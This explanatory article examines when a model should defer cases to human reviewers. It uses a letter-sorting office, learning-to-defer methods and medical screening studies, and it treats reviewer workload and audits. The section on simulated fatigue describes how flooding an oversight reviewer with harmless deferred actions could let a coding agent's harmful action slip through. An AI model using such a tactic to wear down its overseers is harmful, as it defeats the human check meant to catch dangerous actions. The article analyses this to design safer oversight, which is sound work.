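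Matsnev scored the questions with F1, which combines the share of questions that were necessary with the share of unclear requests that led to a question. On average, F1 was 0.28 higher than for agents that stated only one confidence. The scores were still low, at 0.68 for household tasks and 0.46 for shopping tasks, compared with about 0.67 for an agent that always asked. Averaged over the five models, the agents correctly judged whether to ask in 68% of household tasks and in 49% of shopping tasks, the latter about the same as a coin toss.

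The extra instructions may also have distracted the agents. Across all the tests, including some with clear requests, the average success rate was 27.0% when the prompt asked for two numbers and 28.6% with the simplest prompt that asked for one. The simulated user also answered necessary questions at once with the complete request, whereas a real customer might take days to answer or leave out the same detail again.

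## The person who receives the case

Passing a letter to the clerk improves the result only if the clerk is more likely than the model to get that letter right. The cost rule for thresholds assumed that the clerk never makes a mistake. Without that assumption, deferring is worthwhile when:

(clerk's chance of being right − model's chance of being right) × cost of an error > cost of a review

Some letters may be so vague that the model is right 60% of the time and the clerk 55%. On the office's fitted curve, 60% corresponds to a margin of 0.75, below the threshold of 1.33, so these letters go to the clerk. For every hundred of them, the office pays for a hundred reviews and gets five more errors than if the model had answered. The model should answer these letters itself, despite its low confidence.

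On other letters, the model is right 85% of the time and the clerk 97%. The model's margin on these letters is 1.86, so the model answers. Deferring a hundred of them would prevent 12 errors but require a hundred reviews. If an error costs as much as four reviews, deferral saves the equivalent of only 48 reviews, so the model should keep the letters. If an error costs as much as 20 reviews, deferral saves the equivalent of 240, and the letters should go to the clerk. Deferral breaks even when an error costs as much as 8.3 reviews.

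If the clerk were equally accurate on every letter, a margin threshold would still work, but it would have to be lower for a less accurate clerk. When one error counts as much as four reviews, the threshold is 1.33 for a perfect clerk, 1.20 for one who is right 97% of the time and 0.58 for one who is right 80% of the time. In practice, people find some cases harder than others, and software computes the margin without any information about the person.

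### Learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed learning to defer, which trains a model to take into account the person who receives the case. In their example, a model is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, so an ordinary reject option would pass such cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty.

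Learning to defer makes a small change to the training objective. With a reject option, each case the model passes on adds a fixed penalty to the training loss. Learning to defer adds the person's loss on that case instead. Madras and colleagues proved that the two objectives are equivalent if the person's loss is the same on every case. They report that learning to defer could make the combined decisions more accurate and less biased, but they simulated the people in their experiments.

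Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave a practical way to train a classifier like this. Each training example has three parts: the input, the right answer and the person's decision. If only errors matter and reviews are free, the best rule is to defer when:

P(person is right | x) ≥ P(model's best answer is right | x)

To learn this rule, the classifier gets one extra output, which stands for deferral. For each training letter, the loss is:

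loss = −log(probability of the right department) − log(probability of deferral)

The second term applies only if the clerk got that letter right. At the minimum of the expected loss, the probability of each department is its true probability divided by 1 + P(clerk is right), and the probability of deferral is P(clerk is right) divided by the same number. The divisor cancels, which leaves:

logit of the best answer − logit of deferral = log(P(best answer is right) ÷ P(clerk is right))

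This is also a decision margin, with deferral as one of the options. For the vague letters it is log(0.60 ÷ 0.55) = 0.09, so the model answers. For the others it is log(0.85 ÷ 0.97) = −0.13, so the model defers. The top-two margin, with a threshold of 1.33, gives the opposite decisions. The office would still have to add the cost of a review, which Mozannar and Sontag say their analysis can include.

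A simpler method is to train the classifier as usual, train a second model to predict whether the person will be right, and compare the two confidences. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail when the classifier is too simple to fit all the data. In their example, a person classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, while a straight line can separate the classes only in the smaller group. A linear classifier trained on both groups fits neither well. Joint training could fit the line to the smaller group and leave the larger one to the person.

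Their proof that minimizing the loss leads to the best rule assumes a classifier that can represent any function, so it does not cover such simple classifiers. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out a related gap in later losses that extend this one to several experts. Even if some classifier and deferral rule of the permitted kind would make no errors, minimizing these losses may fail to find them.

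The need for data on human decisions is a bigger obstacle for most offices. The clerk sees only deferred letters, so the office has no record of what the clerk would have done with the rest. If the office also treats the clerk's choice as the right answer, the clerk will always appear right. The office needs an independent record, such as which department eventually resolved the matter.

Small differences also take many cases to measure. The office would need about 780 vague letters sorted by both the model and the clerk for the gap between 60% and 55% to be twice its standard error, assuming their errors are unrelated. About 45 letters would be enough for the gap between 85% and 97%. Madras and colleagues suggest that the decisions could come from many people instead of one, which would make the data easier to collect but could hide differences between clerks.

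### Choosing between a model and radiologists

CoDoC, a system from Google, applies the comparison to medical images without retraining the diagnostic model. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, describe how it works:

1. Collect past cases with the model's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis.
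2. Estimate how scores are distributed among patients with and without the disease, separately for cases the clinicians called positive and negative.
3. Smooth these estimates, because there are few cases with the disease.
4. At each score, compare the expected accuracy of the model and the clinicians, and defer where the clinicians do better.

CoDoC therefore uses the same kind of input as a margin trigger, but it uses the clinicians' record to determine which scores lead to deferral. The results below are for mammograms from 25,856 women in England. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer who were cleared.

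| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The second CoDoC setting did better than the radiologists on both measures. The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives, although these specificities imply a reduction of about a fifth. The first setting found more cancers but raised the share of healthy women recalled from 3.9% to 4.9%. Dvijotham and colleagues count this specificity as no worse than the radiologists' because they allowed a difference of up to five percentage points.

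They also tested five commercial systems that detect tuberculosis in chest X-rays. CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of them. For the other two, no rule based on the confidence score could have produced a significant improvement. Deferral can raise accuracy only if the person and the model make different mistakes and the score helps to distinguish the cases that each gets wrong. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports a favorable example, in which radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis of the liver and the model was better at detecting early fibrosis.

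These were comparisons with past decisions. The radiologists in the English data had read every mammogram as part of their normal work, so the results don't show how they would perform if they saw only the cases the software passed on. Google DeepMind (2023) described the settings it explored as hypothetical.

### Evidence from screening programs

Verboom and colleagues also used past exams to study a rule closer to a margin trigger. Under this rule, software clears or recalls a woman if it is confident in its prediction, and two radiologists read the other exams. Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025) reports that the test used more than 41,000 Dutch mammograms from 2003 to 2018. According to Healthcare in Europe, one measure of uncertainty resulted in 6.6 detected cancers and 23.7 recalls per 1,000 exams,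 similar to the rates for two radiologists.

The largest study in working clinics is PRAIM, which covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between 2021 and 2023. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe software that tags exams as normal when it rates them clearly unsuspicious. If a radiologist clears an exam that the software rates highly suspicious, an alert prompts the radiologist to look again. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. They also recalled slightly fewer women when using it.

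Radiologists still read every exam, so the study tested how they divided their attention more than it tested deferral. They also chose when to use the software, and the study's adjustment may not have removed every difference this caused. MASAI, a Swedish trial, avoided that problem by assigning women at random. Its software marked suspicious areas and sent low-risk exams to one radiologist and high-risk exams to two. ICT Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* reports 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women in the two years after screening, compared with 1.76 in the group whose exams two radiologists read without the software. The software used estimated risk to decide which exams needed a second radiologist. Risk differs from uncertainty because software can be confident that an exam shows cancer.

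Neither program let software clear a woman by itself. Jessie Gommers, first author of the MASAI results, says in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* that at least one radiologist still has to read each exam.

A smaller planned trial would test full deferral with a language model. According to its registry entry (Syfrah, 2026), cardiologists would review only the heart disease diagnoses that the software flagged as uncertain, and the others would stand without review. With seven clinicians and 110 cases, the trial could show a large saving in time but would be too small to rule out a modest loss of accuracy.

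### Showing the model's answer

The office also has to decide what the clerk sees. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, tested this with written reports on spinal scans. A language model estimated the probability that each report described a particular disorder, and the team picked the 30 of 540 predictions closest to 50%. They gave these to 20 biomedical researchers who did not specialize in spinal disorders.

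Each participant answered first. If the answer matched the model's, the participant moved on to the next report. If it differed, the participant saw the model's probability and its main reasons for and against the disorder, and could change the answer. All 20 participants became more accurate. On average, they also did better with guidance than the model alone.

That second result shows that participants did more than defer to the model. With only two possible answers, someone who switched at every disagreement would match the model's accuracy. To beat it, participants had to switch more often when the model was right than when it was wrong, and Strong and colleagues found that they did.

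The procedure could not correct cases in which the participant and the model made the same mistake. The test had no comparison group that only took a second look, or that learned only that the model was unsure. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning that another reader disagreed, rather than from the reasons. The test also does not show what happens if people see the model's answer before forming their own. According to the liver study, showing a model's result directly can bias radiologists.

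Showing the model's answer can help when the model is not especially uncertain. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with assistance and 65% without it. The answer may help less on deferred cases, because the software defers the cases where its answer is least reliable. A clerk who knows that the model is right on 90% of all letters may trust it too much on those with small margins, so the display should give the model's accuracy on deferred letters instead.

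### Hours, queues and hard cases

Suppose the office grows to 10,000 letters a day and the model answers 80% of them. At three minutes each, the other 2,000 take 100 hours. Thirteen clerks on eight-hour days can work 104 hours. If a new product raises the share of deferred letters from 20% to 22%, the work takes 110 hours and the backlog grows by 120 letters a day.

Queues form even when there is enough time on average, because letters arrive irregularly. For a single clerk, with random arrivals and review times that vary widely around three minutes, a standard formula gives:

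average wait = review time × share of time busy ÷ (1 − share of time busy)

Letters wait an average of 12 minutes for a clerk who is busy 80% of the time, and 57 minutes for one who is busy 95% of the time. A growing queue also pressures clerks to spend less time on each letter, which is likely to make them less accurate.

The three-minute estimate may be too low if it comes from ordinary mail. In PRAIM, radiologists averaged 39 seconds on an exam tagged as normal and 67 seconds on any other exam. In the group that used the software, those other exams were 41% of the total but took about 54% of the reading time. If the office's deferred letters took four and a half minutes each, its clerks would need 150 hours a day.

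Accuracy figures from ordinary mail can mislead in the same way. A clerk who is right on 99% of the easiest 80% of letters and 89% of the rest has an overall accuracy of 97%. If the model takes over the easy letters, the clerk's accuracy falls to 89% without any change in skill or effort. Using the 97% figure would overstate the benefit of deferral.

Automation can also create new kinds of review. Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* describes British research from March 2026 in which software replaced one of two readers. The software and the human reader needed a third expert to settle their disagreements more often than two human readers did.

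When there is too little time for every deferred letter, the office should review those where the clerk adds most. Suppose its clerks can review only 1,200 of these 2,000 letters:

| Letters | Number | Model is right | Clerk is right | Errors prevented per 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague requests | 800 | 55% | 60% | 5 |
| Poor handwriting | 500 | 70% | 95% | 25 |
| New products | 700 | 75% | 85% | 10 |

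If the clerks start with the letters on which the model is least accurate, as a margin rule would, they review all the vague requests and 400 of the handwritten letters, which prevents 40 + 100 = 140 errors. If they instead review the handwritten letters and those about new products, they prevent 125 + 70 = 195 errors in the same number of hours.

### Simulated fatigue

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that deferring more cases can make a system less safe because it tires the reviewer. In the simulation, software scores the risk of actions proposed by a coding agent, such as deleting files, and passes those above a threshold to a person. The person catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, C, and then becomes less reliable:

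reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (reviews beyond C)

With C at 50, the person catches half of the dangerous actions after 75 reviews and a fifth after 90. Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions. The fewest dangerous actions got through, 22%, when the software sent 72% of all actions to the person. When it sent every action, 39% got through. With C at 25, the fewest got through, 42%, when the software sent 64% of all actions, and 57% got through when it sent every action.

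No human reviewers took part. Turan acknowledges that the harm from too many reviews follows from the assumed formula. The formula also includes no recovery after a break. The result shows what would happen if people tired in this way, but not whether they do or how many reviews it takes.

The simulation also suggests that an attacker could hide a harmful action by getting the software to defer many harmless ones to the person first. When the software deferred 88% of routine actions and C was 25, the harmful action got through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. When it deferred only 26% of routine actions, the attack did not work until there were about 100 harmless ones.

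Turan describes two earlier methods that address parts of this problem. FALCON includes a fatigue curve when it learns which cases to defer. DeCCaF limits how many cases each person receives and considers how serious different errors are, but it assumes that each person's error rate stays constant. A simple version for the office would be to cap the number of letters each clerk reviews per day and choose the letters where review prevents the most serious errors. The office would have to base the cap on its own clerks' results at different times of day.

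### Errors with wide margins

A margin rule never sends the clerk a wrong answer with a wide margin, so even a very good clerk can't correct it. If 2% of the 8,000 automatic answers are wrong, 160 letters a day go to the wrong department unchecked. If the threshold were raised, clerks would find these errors only slowly. Among letters that the model gets right 98% of the time, they would have to review 50 on average to find one error, which would take two and a half hours.

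In PRAIM, for example, the software tagged 154,891 exams as normal in the group that used it, and radiologists later found cancer in 20 of those women. If the tag had been the final decision, the program would have missed these cancers at that screening. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that even then, detection would have been 16.7% higher than without the software, partly because its alerts caught cancers that a radiologist had overlooked. Accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, although the second radiologist might have found some of these anyway. The 20 exclude any cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

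Random audits, which the office also needs to measure its error rate, can reveal errors like these whatever their margin. They catch few errors directly, since checking 100 of the 8,000 answers takes five hours and finds two of the 160 errors on average. But audits can also show patterns, such as job applications that keep going to billing, which the office can then correct for all letters.

Audits are much less likely to catch rare errors. In PRAIM, there was about one cancer per 7,700 exams tagged as normal. At that rate, a random check of 1,000 such exams would have only a 12% chance of including at least one cancer. A program that can't tolerate such errors needs another safeguard, such as a second model trained on different data or a radiologist who reads every exam.

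The office can improve its chances by checking unusual letters more often, as long as it corrects for this in its estimate:

estimated errors = sum over groups of (errors found ÷ share of the group checked)

Suppose 500 of the 8,000 automatic answers are for letters from new senders. The office checks 100 of these and finds ten errors, then checks 100 of the other 7,500 and finds one. The estimate is 10 ÷ 0.2 + 1 ÷ 0.0133 = 50 + 75 = 125 errors. The 75 is very uncertain because it comes from a single error, but the 50 is enough to justify sending all letters from new senders to a clerk, whatever their margin, if the clerk is more accurate on them.

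Clerks should sort the audited letters without seeing the model's answer, so that it cannot influence them. If the office later establishes the right department for each letter, the audit will also show how accurately clerks sort letters that the model normally answers, and learning to defer requires that information.
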